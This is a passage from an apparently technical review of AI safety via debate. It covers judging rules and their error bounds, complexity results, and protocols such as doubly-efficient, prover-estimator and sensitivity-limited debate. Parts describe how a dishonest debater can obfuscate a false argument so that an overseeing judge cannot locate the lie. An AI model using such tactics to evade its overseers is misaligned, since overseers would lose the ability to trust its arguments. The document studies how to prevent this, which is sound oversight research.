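The coin flips favoured debater 1 in three of the four highlighted pairs. If debater 1 has c, it wins whatever debater 2 says. If it has only b, it wins unless debater 2 has c.

In a large debate, the right debater looks for a highlighted argument that beats every highlighted argument its opponent has. Let X be the number of highlighted arguments available to the right debater, and Y the number available to the wrong one. Any one of the X arguments beats all Y of the others with probability 2^−Y, because it has to win Y coin tosses. The coins are independent, so the chance that all X arguments fail is (1 − 2^−Y)^X. If at least one succeeds, the right debater plays it and wins for certain. If none does, we can assume the worst and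 give the debate to the wrong debater. This gives

judge's error ≤ E[(1 − 2^−Y)^X],

where E stands for the average over scenarios and over all the ways the highlighting could turn out. (If X and Y are both zero, the expression counts as 1.)

The bound applies to the average error over all the rules the judge might draw, so at least one of them has an error no higher than the bound. A judge who draws a single rule and keeps it has a slightly weaker guarantee, which is that at most one rule in ten can have an error more than ten times the average.

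Under these rules, the right debater usually has a definite winning argument and doesn't need to randomise. In the four-argument game, playing a definite argument was a disadvantage because a wrong debater could copy it. Copying rarely works here, because an argument wins by beating the one or two highlighted arguments that this particular opponent has. A wrong debater who played the same argument would face an opponent with many highlighted arguments, about half of which would beat it.

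### A calculation with 10,000 arguments against 100

Suppose the right debater has 10,000 arguments, the wrong debater has 100, and the judge highlights 1% of each. On average, the right debater has 100 highlighted arguments and the wrong debater has one. If the counts are exactly 100 and one, the right debater lacks a winning argument with probability 2^−100, which is less than one in 10^30.

Heckett and Conitzer introduce the idea with 1,000 arguments against 100, but those numbers are inconsistent. Highlighting 1% of 1,000 arguments gives about 10, but a probability of 2^−100 requires 100.

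The figure of 2^−100 also holds only if the judge highlights exactly one of the wrong debater's arguments. The judge often highlights more than one, and those cases produce nearly all of the error.

| Wrong debater's highlighted arguments | Probability | Chance that the right debater has no winning argument |
|---|---|---|
| 0 or 1 | 0.736 | Practically 0 |
| 2 | 0.185 | Practically 0 |
| 3 | 0.061 | 0.000004 |
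| 4 | 0.015 | 0.002 |
| 5 | 0.003 | 0.04 |
| 6 or more | 0.0005 | 0.25 |

Multiplying across each row and adding the products gives a bound of about 0.0003, or three wrong verdicts in 10,000 debates. With 1,000 arguments against 100 and the same highlighting rate, the bound is about 0.046.

### Why the error falls so fast

The table also suggests how the bound behaves as the right debater's advantage grows. Let r be the number of arguments on the right side divided by the number on the wrong side. The wrong debater becomes dangerous only when 2^Y is about as large as X, so it needs roughly log₂ r highlighted arguments, but on average it gets about one. With that average, the chance of getting y highlighted arguments falls roughly like 1/y!, which shrinks faster than any fixed negative power of 2^y.

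The error therefore falls faster than 1/r, 1/r², 1/r¹⁰⁰ or any other fixed power. Heckett and Conitzer derive this from a more general theorem. Let m be the fewest arguments the right debater ever has and n the most the wrong debater ever has, so that r = m/n, and let the judge highlight each argument with probability α/n. The theorem divides the possible values of X and Y into a grid. For each cell, it multiplies the worst chance of failure by an upper limit on the probability of landing there. One of these limits says that the wrong debater gets at least ν log₂ r highlighted arguments with probability at most

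e^(−α) × r^(−ν log₂(ν log₂(r) / (eα))).

The e inside the logarithm must be Euler's number, about 2.718, as it is in the paper's appendix and code. Reading it as ε, the theorem's symbol for the share of scenarios that break its assumptions, would mean dividing by zero when ε = 0, as in the economists' debate.

Choosing simple values for the grid gives a formula that depends only on r and holds when r is at least 4:

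e^(−√r/2) + (2/e)^(r/2) + (1/e) × r^(−log₄(log₄(r)/e)).

The exponent in the last term grows with r, so the error eventually drops below any fixed power, though r may have to be very large before it does. For r = 100 the formula gives 0.20, while the direct calculation above gave 0.0003. The short formula is useful for proving how the error behaves in the limit, but for an actual debate it is better to compute the average directly.

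### The economists again

In the economists' debate, the stronger side has 35,960 possible submissions and the weaker side has 70, so the ratio r is about 514. Heckett and Conitzer have the politician highlight each set with a probability of 0.0045, so on average the stronger economist has 162 highlighted sets and the weaker one has 0.3. With a grid of 20 cells, their code gives an error of at most 0.000035, so the politician would pick the wrong economist less than once in 28,000 debates.

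That figure is still an overestimate. Computing the average directly for the same highlighting probability gives about 0.0000002, or one mistake in five million debates. The seven-letter rule, which only counts qualifying cases, was wrong one time in ten at the best of its three settings.

### Ranking arguments when the options are hidden

Highlighting requires the right debater to know which arguments it has to beat. If the debaters can't see each other's options, the judge can instead rank all the arguments in random order, giving the same argument a separate rank for each debater. Whoever plays the higher-ranked argument wins. Each debater's dominant strategy is then to play its highest-ranked argument, so it doesn't have to guess which arguments its opponent has or how it will play.

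Suppose the right debater has w arguments and the wrong debater has l. Each of these w + l places is equally likely to be the highest, so the wrong debater wins with probability

l/(w + l).

The judge's error is the average of this over the scenarios, counting ½ for any scenario in which neither debater has an argument. This error is again an average over random rankings, so some ranking does at least as well. With 10,000 arguments against 100, the bound is 1/101, or 0.0099, compared with 0.0003 for highlighting.

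For the economists, the bound is 70/36,030, or about 0.0019. The politician would be wrong about once in 515 debates, even if neither economist knew which cases the other could cite. The advantage shrinks quickly as the evidence becomes more balanced. With 22 cases against 18, one economist can choose from 7,315 sets of cases and the other from 3,060, and the bound rises to 0.29. That is lower than the 0.42 of the simple one-in-ten criterion, but the politician would still be wrong in more than a quarter of debates.

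Ranking also works when the debaters know each other's options. It gives a weaker guarantee than highlighting when one side has a large advantage, but it requires much less of the debaters, because each only has to find its own highest-ranked argument to play perfectly.

### Games in which no rule does better

Heckett and Conitzer prove that, with hidden options, no cleverer method could produce an error that always falls much faster than the ranking bound. They construct a game with m arguments in which the right debater has all of them and the wrong debater has a random selection of n. Every rule in this game has an error of at least

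n/(2m).

The game with three arguments against one has m = 3 and n = 1. Its best possible error is 1/6, and its ranking bound is 1/4.

The general proof follows the one for that game. The wrong debater again borrows its strategy from an imagined scenario in which both debaters have every argument, and stays silent when its choice is unavailable. Each argument is now available with probability n/m instead of ⅓, so the wrong debater wins at least n/m times as often as in the imagined scenario. If debater 1 would win there with probability v, the wrong debater's average over the two roles is at least

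½ × (n/m) × v + ½ × (n/m) × (1 − v) = n/(2m).

The ranking bound for this game is n/(m + n), which is always less than twice the lower limit. So in the worst case, ranking is within a factor of two of the best possible rule. With the economists' numbers, 35,960 and 70, the lower limit would be about 0.00097, nearly 28 times the bound of 0.000035 for visible options. This limit applies to the constructed game, though, and the economists' own game might allow a smaller error.

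With visible options, the same construction gives a much weaker result. The right debater now sees which arguments are missing and can choose a reply that exploits the gap. The most the proof can say is that the wrong debater's chance of winning drops by no more than the probability that its imagined choice is unavailable, which averages 1 − n/m. The lower limit becomes

½ − (1 − n/m) = (2n − m)/(2m).

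This lower limit on the error is ½ if both sides have equally many arguments, so the judge can do no better than toss a coin. It is 1/6 if the right debater has one and a half times as many. If the right debater has at least twice as many, the limit is zero or negative, which is uninformative because no error can be below zero. Highlighting is useful precisely when the right debater has many times more arguments, and for those debates the theorem doesn't show how much lower than the highlighting bound the error could go.

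### Checking a rule is easy

Given a complete list of scenarios and a rule, a computer can find the judge's error by solving linear programs, which minimize or maximize a quantity under linear conditions. This takes polynomial time, meaning that the work grows no faster than a fixed power of the length of their description.

In the two-by-two debate from the beginning, the right debater played a with probability p. Finding its best strategy means finding the smallest v for which

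0.3(1 − p) ≤ v and 0.6p ≤ v,

with p between 0 and 1. The solution is v = 0.2 at p = 1/3, as before. In a larger table, the program has one unknown probability for each of the right debater's arguments and one condition for each of the wrong debater's. Standard methods solve such programs in polynomial time. When the debaters know each other's options, the computer solves one program for each scenario, or two in a distinguishing game because the roles can fall either way, and then averages the results.

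When options are hidden, it solves two larger programs, one for each assignment of roles. A debater has to play the same way in scenarios it can't tell apart, so each program has a probability for every combination of what a debater might hold and what it might then say.

### Finding the best rule is hard

The linear program works because the entries in the table are known numbers. When the judge is still choosing the table, the entries are also unknown, and each one is multiplied by the debaters' unknown probabilities, so the conditions are no longer linear.

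Heckett and Conitzer show that finding the best rule is hard by proving that deciding whether a game has any rule with zero error is NP-complete. A yes-or-no problem is in NP if a computer can quickly check a proposed solution, and NP-complete problems are the hardest in NP. A fast method for any one of them would give a fast method for every problem in NP, and nobody has found one.

The proof translates an NP-complete problem, satisfiability (SAT), into a debate. A SAT problem consists of variables that can be true or false and a list of clauses, such as "x or y" and "not x or not y". The question is whether some choice of values makes every clause true. These two clauses become the following debate.

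| Scenario | Who should win | Debater 1 can argue | Debater 2 can argue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variable x | Debater 1 | "x is true" or "x is false" | "x satisfies clause 1" or "x satisfies clause 2" |
| Variable y | Debater 1 | "y is true" or "y is false" | "y satisfies clause 1" or "y satisfies clause 2" |
| Clause 1 (x or y) | Debater 2 | "x is false" or "y is false" | "x satisfies clause 1" or "y satisfies clause 1" |
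| Clause 2 (not x or not y) | Debater 2 | "x is true" or "y is true" | "x satisfies clause 2" or "y satisfies clause 2" |

The error can be zero only if, in every scenario, the debater who is right has a single argument that wins against everything its opponent can say. Mixing arguments at random doesn't relax this requirement, because the debater would still sometimes lose if any argument in the mixture could lose.

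Suppose "x is true" is the sure winner in the scenario for x. It then beats "x satisfies clause 2". Debater 1 can say "x is true" in the scenario for clause 2, so debater 2 can't rely on "x satisfies clause 2" there and needs "y satisfies clause 2" to be a sure winner. That argument has to beat "y is true". Debater 1 therefore can't rely on "y is true" in the scenario for y, and the sure winner there has to be "y is false". The judge ends up with x true and y false, which satisfies both clauses.

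Conversely, any values that satisfy every clause give a perfect rule. The judge lets debater 1 win if it states the chosen value of the variable that debater 2 names, or if it states any chosen value while debater 2 is silent. Otherwise debater 2 wins. The paper's rule leaves out the case of silence, so debater 2 could win every debate by saying nothing, but adding that case fixes the proof. So the debate has a perfect rule exactly when the SAT problem has a solution, and a fast way to find perfect rules would also be a fast way to solve SAT.

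The result also extends to distinguishing games, since labelling each argument with the side of the original table it came from makes the two debaters interchangeable. Hiding the options doesn't make the problem easier either, because in these debates each debater can work out the scenario from its own arguments.

Finding the smallest possible error is at least as hard, since anyone who knew it could see whether it was zero. But NP-completeness concerns the hardest cases. In the debates built from SAT, the right debater never has more arguments than its opponent in a clause scenario, and in a variable scenario it has two arguments while its opponent has one for every clause. Highlighting and ranking don't work well for these debates. A judge who expects the right side to have a large advantage doesn't need to search for the best rule, because a randomly drawn one is probably good enough.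 Heckett and Conitzer leave open whether a computer could find the best rule quickly for some natural kinds of debate.

### Four quadrillion entries

A polynomial-time method is practical only if the description is short enough to write down. The politician's table has 65 million rows and as many columns, which makes about four quadrillion entries. There are more than 10^50 scenarios, each a way of dividing 40 cases among 200 historical periods, so no computer could go through them one by one to find the exact error of a given rule.

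The bounds avoid this calculation because they average over the possible rules for any one scenario. The politician also wouldn't have to write out the whole table. A program could generate any highlight or coin toss on demand from a short published key, as long as the results behaved like random ones. The stronger economist would then need to compare 35,960 sets with its opponent's 70, which is easy for a computer.

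Debates in ordinary language don't come with such a list. A debater would have to search an enormous space of possible statements for one that the rule favours, and might not find it. Heckett and Conitzer ask when debaters who receive a rule in compressed form will respond to it nearly optimally. The bounds in their paper assume that debaters always do. If the right debater overlooks its one winning argument, the tiny error for highlighting no longer applies. Ranking is less affected, since the second-highest argument may win too.

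### What the judge can enforce when debaters take turns

These bounds may not carry over to a debate with turns, because the judge can't enforce every rule there. They do hold in the simplest case, where the debaters speak once each, one after the other, and each has a fixed list of arguments that doesn't depend on what the other has said. The judge applies the highlighting table to the two arguments it hears. A right debater with an argument that beats everything its opponent has can use it whether it speaks first or second, because hearing it in advance doesn't help an opponent who has no answer to it. Under ranking, the highest-ranked argument also wins in either order.

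The difficulty arises when what a debater can say depends on what came before, as with a rebuttal. Treating each complete plan as a single argument then distorts the numbers used in the bounds. In the earlier example with ten openings, the first debater has ten plans and the second has ten billion. The second speaker therefore has more "arguments" regardless of who is right, and when the right debater speaks first, the ranking bound is almost 1. The judge also couldn't rank or highlight two plans separately if they led to the same exchange.

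A useful bound for long debates would have to be based on a count of something the judge can observe, perhaps the number of good replies a debater has at each turn. Such a bound would need its own proof.

### Does the right side have more arguments?

The upper bounds all depend on the right debater having more arguments. Heckett and Conitzer expect this to be generally true, and the idea has been part of the case for debate from the start. OpenAI described debates in which two systems reveal pixels of an image. Its intuition was that an image is more likely to contain pixels that convincingly demonstrate the truth than ones that convincingly demonstrate a lie. Irving and colleagues make a related claim, that lying is harder than refuting a lie, but it is about the quality of the replies. It could be true because of a single decisive refutation, and a rule that rewards the side with more arguments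 to choose from would give that refutation no special weight.

A wrong assumption can make the ranking rule fail almost every time. If the economist who is right has 8 cases and the one who is wrong has 32, the rule picks the wrong economist 99.8% of the time. Suppose this happens in a small share of debates, and the politician can't tell which ones.

| Share of debates in which the wrong side has more cases | Judge's error with the ranking rule |
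|---|---|
| 0 | 0.002 |
| 1% | 0.012 |
| 5% | 0.052 |
| 10% | 0.10 |

Even when only 1% of scenarios are exceptions, they account for most of the error. Switching to highlighting would hardly help, because the theorem's error bound includes the share of exceptional scenarios as an added term. The judge then gains more from knowing when the premise fails than from a better rule.

The judge can't solve the problem by rewarding the side with fewer arguments, because a debater with 32 cases can always behave as if it had only 8. If the right economist always had fewer cases, and every assignment of cases to periods were equally likely, no rule would have an error below ½, which the politician could achieve by tossing a coin.

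The premise may hold for some true answers and not for others. Sornwanee treats λ, the truth's advantage or disadvantage in evidence, as a constant to keep the notation simple, but points out that it could vary with the answer, since some true answers may have little supporting evidence. A drug's rare side effect might be real but appear in only three reports, while hundreds of reports describe patients who took the drug without harm. A judge who counts reports would side with the debater who says the drug is safe.

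## Proofs for judges and debaters with limited computing power

A judge may have every relevant fact and still lack the time to work out the answer. For example, the rules of chess are all the information anyone needs to determine who wins from a given position with perfect play, but nobody could calculate it by hand. Complexity theory, the branch of computer science that classifies problems by the resources they require, has produced several theorems about debates before this kind of judge. The judge in these theorems needs no list of scenarios, and most of the guarantees hold for every question rather than on average. But the theorems assume that the debaters can narrow any disagreement down to a step the judge can check.

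### A separate game for each question

In a debate over a yes-or-no question, Alice argues for yes and Bob for no. The judge announces a procedure that determines what the debaters may send, which parts the judge reads and checks, and who wins. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) points out that such a procedure defines a zero-sum game for each question. A strategy is a program for producing messages. Alice's payoff is the probability that the judge answers yes, and Bob's is the probability that the judge answers no.

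The procedure is correct if, on every question, the debater on the right side has a strategy that wins with some guaranteed probability above one half, whatever the opponent does. In one of the 2023 protocols this probability is 3/5, so the judge's error, the chance that the wrong debater wins, is at most 2/5. Repeating the debate 101 times and taking the majority verdict lowers the error to at most about 2%.

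This kind of guarantee holds even if the opponent plays badly, so it also applies outside equilibrium. But the honest debater must be able to carry out the winning strategy.

### What debaters with unlimited computing power can prove

In their 2018 proposal, Irving and colleagues replaced the human judge with a polynomial-time program and asked which questions it could decide by listening to a debate. Alone, the judge can answer the questions in P, which are those a computer can solve in polynomial time. If one debater supplies a solution for the judge to check, the judge can answer the questions in NP. If a second debater may reply, the judge can also answer questions such as whether there is a proposal to which nobody has a good objection, and each additional turn adds another layer to the questions it can answer.

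If the number of turns can grow polynomially with the length of the question, the judge can decide everything in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory and no limit on time. The proof uses the known result that any PSPACE question can be rewritten as a claim of the form "there is a first statement for Alice such that, for every reply by Bob, there is a second statement for Alice, and so on, such that the judge's check succeeds." The debaters fill in these statements one at a time. If the claim is true, Alice can win whatever Bob replies, and if it is false, Bob can win whatever Alice says, so the judge's error is zero.

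Irving and colleagues use the example of counting primes. There are 18 primes below 64, but suppose Alice claims 19. She has to give a count for each half of the range, and the two counts must add up to 19, so at least one is false. Bob names a half with a false count, Alice splits it again, and they continue until a single number is left.

| Range in dispute | Primes in the range | Alice's count |
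|---|---|---|
| 0 to 63 | 18 | 19 |
| 32 to 63 | 7 | 8 |
| 48 to 63 | 3 | 4 |
| 56 to 63 | 2 | 3 |
| 60 to 63 | 1 | 2 |
| 62 to 63 | 0 | 1 |
| 63 | 0 | 1 |

The judge only has to do some addition and notice that 63 is 7 × 9. If the count covered all numbers of up to 200 binary digits, the debate would take 200 rounds, whereas the best counting method that Irving and colleagues cite takes about 2^100 steps.

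The weakness is that Bob can't name the false half without knowing how many primes each half contains, which is as hard to work out as the answer to the original question. To get around this, the proof assumes that both debaters have unlimited computing power. Irving and colleagues describe their complexity results only as analogies, and don't expect practical machine learning to solve every problem in PSPACE.

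### How little the judge has to read

If the debaters have unlimited computing power, the judge doesn't need to read most of the debate. *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) counts the total bits of the question and the debate that a judge must inspect to reach the right verdict.

Their main technique is cross-examination. Suppose the answer comes from a circuit, a computation made of simple logic gates with two inputs each. Alice writes down the output of every gate. Bob either accepts her record or names one gate whose output doesn't follow from its inputs. The judge reads which gate Bob named, then looks up Alice's values for that gate and its two inputs. In a circuit with a million gates, naming a gate takes 20 bits and checking it takes three more, so the judge reads 23 bits of a record more than a million bits long.

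The same technique works on the judge's procedure. The debaters first hold a debate of the 2018 kind. Alice then writes out every step the judge would take in evaluating it, and Bob points to a mistake. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that the problems a judge can decide by reading a number of bits proportional to log n, where n is the length of the question, are exactly those in PSPACE/poly, which is PSPACE with some fixed extra advice for each question length.

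The judge can't manage with much less. A judge who reads ℓ bits one at a time, choosing each based on the earlier ones, can reach fewer than 2^ℓ different positions, counting every possible sequence of choices. If the answer depends on every bit of an n-bit question, the judge must therefore read at least log₂ n bits, which is about 20 for a million-bit question. Tossing coins hardly helps, since a judge who may be wrong a third of the time still needs about 17.

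Brown-Cohen and colleagues' upper limit on the number of bits needed depends on the size of the circuit. For a question of n = 1 million bits, the limit is 43 bits for a procedure with n² gates and 63 for one with n³. Their conclusion that about 20 bits are enough, however complex the problem is, is therefore too optimistic as a general figure. But nobody can currently prove that such problems need more than the minimum. Showing that even one problem in NP requires log₂ n + 6 bits would improve on the best known lower bounds on circuit size.

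Either way, the judge reads very little, but the debaters have to do much more work. Alice's record is as long as the computation, and in the hardest cases both debaters must first solve a PSPACE problem.

### Private messages

The debaters in these models see every message. *Making games short* (Feige and Kilian, 1997) studies refereed games, in which each debater can exchange private messages with the judge. The judge could always pass these messages on, so private channels cannot reduce what the judge can do. But they can bring back the need for mixed strategies, as simultaneous moves do.

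For example, suppose Alice claims a false total for a ten-page account book, so she has to falsify one page. Bob can ask the judge to check one page against the bank's records. If he sees the book before choosing and knows the true figures, he names the false page and the judge's error is 0. If he has to choose without seeing the book, and Alice doesn't see his choice either, they are playing a version of matching pennies. Each picks a page at random, and Bob misses the false page nine times out of ten, so the error is 0.9. If Alice could see Bob's choice before falsifying a page, she would always falsify a different one, and the error would be 1.

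Hiding what one debater says from the other can greatly increase the range of problems a judge can decide. *Checking generalized debates with small space and randomness* (2012) considers judges with very little memory and a fixed number of coin tosses. When both debaters see everything, such a judge can decide only the problems in P. When one debater sees nothing the other says, the judge can decide every problem in PSPACE. A likely reason is that a debater who can't see the other's challenges can't adapt false answers to them.

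According to Brown-Cohen and colleagues, Feige and Kilian's result lets a judge decide PSPACE problems in fewer rounds than standard proof systems with a single debater. The method turns the judge's procedure into algebra, so the procedure must be fully written down. The debaters still have unlimited computing power.

### Obfuscated arguments

In 2020 Beth Barnes described what can go wrong when debaters have ordinary computing power. To explain the problem, *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* uses her example of a number N that is the product of two large primes, say of 100 digits each. Alice claims that N is prime. To support this, she divides the numbers from 2 up to the square root of N into ten intervals and claims that none contains a factor. Bob has to choose the interval for which this is false. Alice divides that interval into ten again, and the debate goes on for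 about a hundred rounds, until the judge can test a single number by division.

Both debaters know that Alice is lying because the Miller–Rabin test quickly detects composite numbers without finding their factors. But to choose the right interval, Bob would have to find a factor, and the security of RSA encryption depends on this being practically impossible. If he guesses, his chance of reaching the factor is roughly one in 10^100.

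The judge can't accept Bob's word that the argument contains an error somewhere, because a dishonest Bob could say the same about a correct argument.

If the debaters have unlimited computing power, Bob has a strategy that always wins, so the judge's error is zero. With limited computing power, Bob can't carry out that strategy. If we remove every strategy that would take longer than the age of the universe, Alice wins almost every time with a false claim, under the same procedure. *Avoiding Obfuscation* notes that arguments like this also arose in Barnes's earlier work with debates without anyone designing them, which suggests that debaters may drift towards them.

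### Following an agreed program

One fix is to stop Alice choosing how to break the question down. In doubly-efficient debate, Brown-Cohen and colleagues give both debaters a fixed program or plan that would answer the question if someone carried it out in full. The plan may include questions for people, such as whether a study has a clear methodological flaw. The debaters predict the answers from what they have learned about human judgement, and only the judge asks a real person.

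The simplest version uses cross-examination:

1. Alice carries out the plan and writes down the result of every step.
2. Bob carries out the same plan and names the first step where Alice's record differs from his own.
3. The judge checks that step, which takes at most one human judgement.

Bob finds the mistake by doing the same work as Alice and comparing results, so obfuscation doesn't work here. If the plan for testing N is the Miller–Rabin test, both can run it quickly, but trying every possible factor would take too long for either of them. The honest debater wins every time with a polynomial amount of work, even against an opponent with unlimited computing power. Honest play is therefore a dominant strategy, and the judge's error is zero on every question.

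If the judge can't look up one step in a long record, the debaters can instead narrow the program down by halves. Alice states what the computer's memory should contain halfway through the program, Bob says which half contains the mistake, and they repeat this on that half until one step is left. A program of a million steps takes 20 rounds, but the judge has to read a full description of the memory in each round.

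### When people disagree

Human judgement is noisier than a computer program. For example, perhaps 75% of people would say that a given study is flawed. In the version of debate that allows for this, Alice states the probability of a yes at each step, and the debaters draw the actual answer with that probability. To make the draw, each picks a number between 0 and 1 without seeing the other's, and they add the two and keep only the fractional part, so 0.7 and 0.6 give 0.3. The result is uniformly random as long as one of them picks uniformly at random, so neither can rig the draw. Bob can stop the debate if he thinks Alice's probability is wrong. The judge then asks many people the question, and Alice wins if the share who say yes is close to the probability she stated.

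Small errors can still go unnoticed. If a thousand items on a checklist must all pass, and each passes independently with probability 0.999 instead of for certain, the whole list passes only 37% of the time, although nobody would notice an error of 0.001 in a single item. The theorem therefore requires a plan whose result isn't too sensitive to such errors. If no human answer changes in probability by more than δ, the probability of the final result may change by at most Kδ, for some modest constant K.

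For such plans, the number of human judgements is proportional to K² and doesn't grow with the length of the plan. But the constant in the published protocol is impractically large. With K = 1, the formula requires the judge to collect about 20 million human answers to the disputed question. Brown-Cohen and colleagues note that the constants differ in their computer-checked version of the proof, and that they weren't trying to make them small.

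A more basic limitation is that Alice has to write out the whole argument in enough detail for a person to check any part of it. For a large piece of software, she would have to explain how and why every part works. Debate seemed attractive because it could avoid this by going into detail only where the debaters disagree.

### Estimating where the mistake is

In *Avoiding Obfuscation*, Alice again chooses the breakdown, but Bob now says how likely each of her claims is instead of having to find her mistake.

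1. Alice answers the question, and Bob states a probability that the answer is yes.
2. Alice splits the question into a few subclaims.
3. Bob assigns probabilities to the subclaims.
4. Alice picks a subclaim whose probability she thinks is wrong, says whether it is too high or too low, and splits that subclaim in turn.
5. After d rounds, the judge compares Bob's last probability with human judgement.

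Alice earns a small reward at the start if her answer agrees with a random draw from Bob's estimate. In every later round, the amount at stake depends on the gap between Bob's earlier probability and the one his new probabilities imply. Alice gains this amount if she named the direction of the gap correctly and loses it otherwise. Bob's reward is always the negative of Alice's.

Suppose Alice defends a false claim with ten subclaims, exactly one of which is false, and neither debater can tell which. Bob says that each is 90% likely to be true. Alice can't exploit the false subclaim because she can't locate it either. Whichever one she picks is probably true, so Bob is off by only 0.1. If she hides the mistake in the same way again, he is off by about 0.01 in the next round.

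An honest Alice must also be able to beat a dishonest Bob, and this depends on how fragile her argument is. An argument is ρ-stable if reversing each subclaim's answer with probability at most ε changes the conclusion with probability at most ρε. (The original version of the paper defined stability differently, which led to an error in the main theorem. Three of the present authors found and corrected it in 2026.)

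Suppose ρ is 4 and the debate has a depth of 3. The starting reward is 1/256, and the later rounds have stakes of 1/64, 1/16, 1/4 and 1. If Bob's first estimate for a true claim is too low by e, he saves e/256 on the starting reward, but his later estimates have to be consistent with it. Since the argument is stable, at least one of his estimates for the subclaims must be wrong by e/4, and Alice picks that one. The error is at least e/16 a round later and e/64 when human judgement exposes it at full stakes. If Bob corrected himself sooner, the stakes would be smaller but the error would be larger by the same factor. In every case he loses e/64, which is four times what he saved.

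If Alice's argument were fragile, Bob could make his errors shrink much faster and end with a profit. An honest Alice therefore loses if she has only a fragile argument, even when her answer is right. The rule rejects some true answers to avoid accepting false ones.

### Why this guarantee is only an average

The proof has to show that Bob can produce good enough probabilities without much more computing power than Alice. It builds his strategy out of hers. The construction starts with uniform estimates, looks for a way Alice could tell them from the truth, adjusts them to remove it, and repeats. After a limited number of corrections, Alice can profit by at most a small amount.

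This construction works only once Alice's strategy is fixed. The result is therefore about a Stackelberg equilibrium, in which the leader, Alice, commits to a strategy and the follower, Bob, responds to it as well as possible. Bob has no single honest strategy that is good against every strategy Alice could choose.

The proof also checks Bob's estimates over a distribution of questions. Suppose that a thousand questions look alike to both debaters, and the answer to 300 of them is yes. Bob says 0.3 every time. He is never exactly right on a single question, because the truth is always 0 or 1. But if Alice bets every time that 0.3 is too low, she gains 0.7 on 300 questions and loses 0.3 on the other 700, so her total is zero. She may still collect 0.7 for a false argument on one particular question, so the payoff measures how reliable she is in general but doesn't show whether she is right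 on that question.

In the example, an Alice who always answers correctly earns at least 1/256 per debate. One who is right on 90% of questions earns at most 0.9/256, plus a small allowance for imperfections in Bob's estimates. So the leader's best strategy is to be right almost always. By the theorem, Alice answers more than 95% of questions correctly if neither debater could gain more than about 0.00004 by playing better, the imperfections in Bob's estimates are no larger than that, and honest, stable arguments exist for nearly all questions.

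Another difficulty is that the computation Bob needs in the proof grows in proportion to 2^(3q), where q is the number of subclaims in a round. That factor is about a billion for ten subclaims and more than 10^89 for 99. The construction also requires the true answers at every correction, so nobody could use it to produce Bob. It shows only that a Bob of limited size exists, and training would have to find him.

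### Refusing fragile arguments

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) solves the same class of problems with a simpler protocol. Bob either shows that Alice's argument is too fragile or picks one of her subclaims at random, so he no longer has to estimate anything.

Their example is a claim that is true if most of the published papers on a subject are sound and support it. Alice says that two-thirds do. If the claim is actually false, no more than half of the papers support it, so she must be lying about at least a sixth of all the papers. Those lies are among the two-thirds that she listed as supporting the claim. If Bob picks one of the listed papers at random, he therefore finds a lie with a probability of at least

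(1/6) / (2/3) = 1/4.

Bob doesn't need to know which papers are bad. He only has to understand how the conclusion depends on them.

If Alice says instead that 50 of the 99 papers support the claim, a single lie is enough to reverse the majority. Bob has only a 1/50 chance of finding it by checking one of the 50 at random, and he can be sure of finding it only by checking all 50. Under the protocol, he can point out that the argument is too sensitive, and Alice loses immediately. In general, if Alice says that m papers support the claim and the claim is false, at least m − 49 of these answers are false, so Bob's chance of finding a lie with one random check is at least (m − 49)/m.

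| Papers said to support the claim, out of 99 | Bob's chance of picking a lie | Average debates needed to catch a liar at depth 3, at most |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.02 | 125,000 |
| 55 | 0.11 | 770 |
| 60 | 0.18 | 162 |
| 66 | 0.26 | 59 |
| 80 | 0.39 | 17 |

The last column assumes that Alice supports each subclaim with another 99 subclaims, and so on for three levels. The number of debates is (1/p)³, where p is Bob's chance.

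The general measure is fractional block sensitivity, a concept from the study of how many queries an algorithm needs. A sensitive block is a set of subclaims whose answers, if all reversed, would reverse the conclusion. Bob gives the subclaims weights with the smallest possible sum such that every sensitive block has a total weight of at least 1. He then picks each subclaim with a probability proportional to its weight. The sum of all the weights is the fractional block sensitivity, and it equals the stability ρ in prover-estimator debate.

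For example, suppose that a medicine works if the factory used the right compound and at least two of three trials succeeded. Alice says that the compound was right and all three trials succeeded. A lie about the compound alone would reverse the conclusion, and so would lies about any two trials. The best weights are 1 for the compound and ½ for each trial, which add up to 2.5. Bob therefore picks the compound with probability 0.4 and each trial with probability 0.2. If Alice's lies reverse the conclusion, he finds one at least 40% of the time.

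The full protocol sets a limit ρ on the sensitivity and goes through d levels. At each level, Alice splits the current claim into subclaims and answers every one. She loses if her answers don't support the claim or if the argument's sensitivity exceeds ρ. Otherwise, Bob picks a subclaim to debate at the next level. At the last level, the judge compares a single answer with human judgement.

If Alice's answer to the current claim is false and she passes both checks, her false answers to the subclaims must form a sensitive block. Bob therefore picks one of them with probability at least 1/ρ, which leaves her defending another false claim. Over d levels, she ends up contradicting human judgement with probability at least 1/ρ^d. With ρ = 4 and d = 3, this is at least 1/64, so catching a liar takes at most 64 debates on average, and at most 293 are needed for a 99% chance of catching one. The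 full tree, by comparison, has 99³ = 970,299 claims at the bottom.

### A guarantee for every question

An honest Alice with a sufficiently stable argument wins each of these debates with certainty, whatever Bob does. No strategy can do better, so honesty is a dominant strategy for her. If the judge rejects Alice's answer as soon as she loses one debate, a false answer survives 293 debates at most 1% of the time. These results hold for each question separately rather than on average over a distribution of questions, so a success on one question can't cancel out a mistake on another. Bob's method also doesn't depend on Alice's strategy.

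Li and colleagues describe honest play as dominant for Bob as well. This is only approximately true, because a Bob who knew where the lie was would do better to go straight to it. But when the honest method wins at least 99% of the time, he has very little to gain by doing so.

They also expect training to be more stable when honest play is dominant than when it depends on a Stackelberg equilibrium. A debater with a dominant strategy can aim for the same strategy throughout training, whereas Bob in prover-estimator debate has to change his strategy whenever Alice changes hers.

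An honest Alice is certain to win only if human judgement is perfectly consistent. If people answered 1% of the final questions wrongly, she would lose at least one of 293 debates about 95% of the time, and the judge would then reject a true answer. Putting each final question to three people and taking the majority answer would reduce that figure to about 8%, if their mistakes are independent, but it would not correct a mistake that most people share.

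Alice must also be able to answer every subclaim she makes, and to find a breakdown that is stable at every level. A long mathematical proof is about as fragile as an argument can be, because one false step invalidates it. If a conclusion requires all 99 of its subclaims to be true, its sensitivity is 99, and random sampling is no better than searching the whole tree. *Avoiding Obfuscation* suggests that debaters could give such proofs in a form a computer can check, and use debate only for conclusions that rest on many pieces of uncertain evidence.

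### A limit on all such protocols

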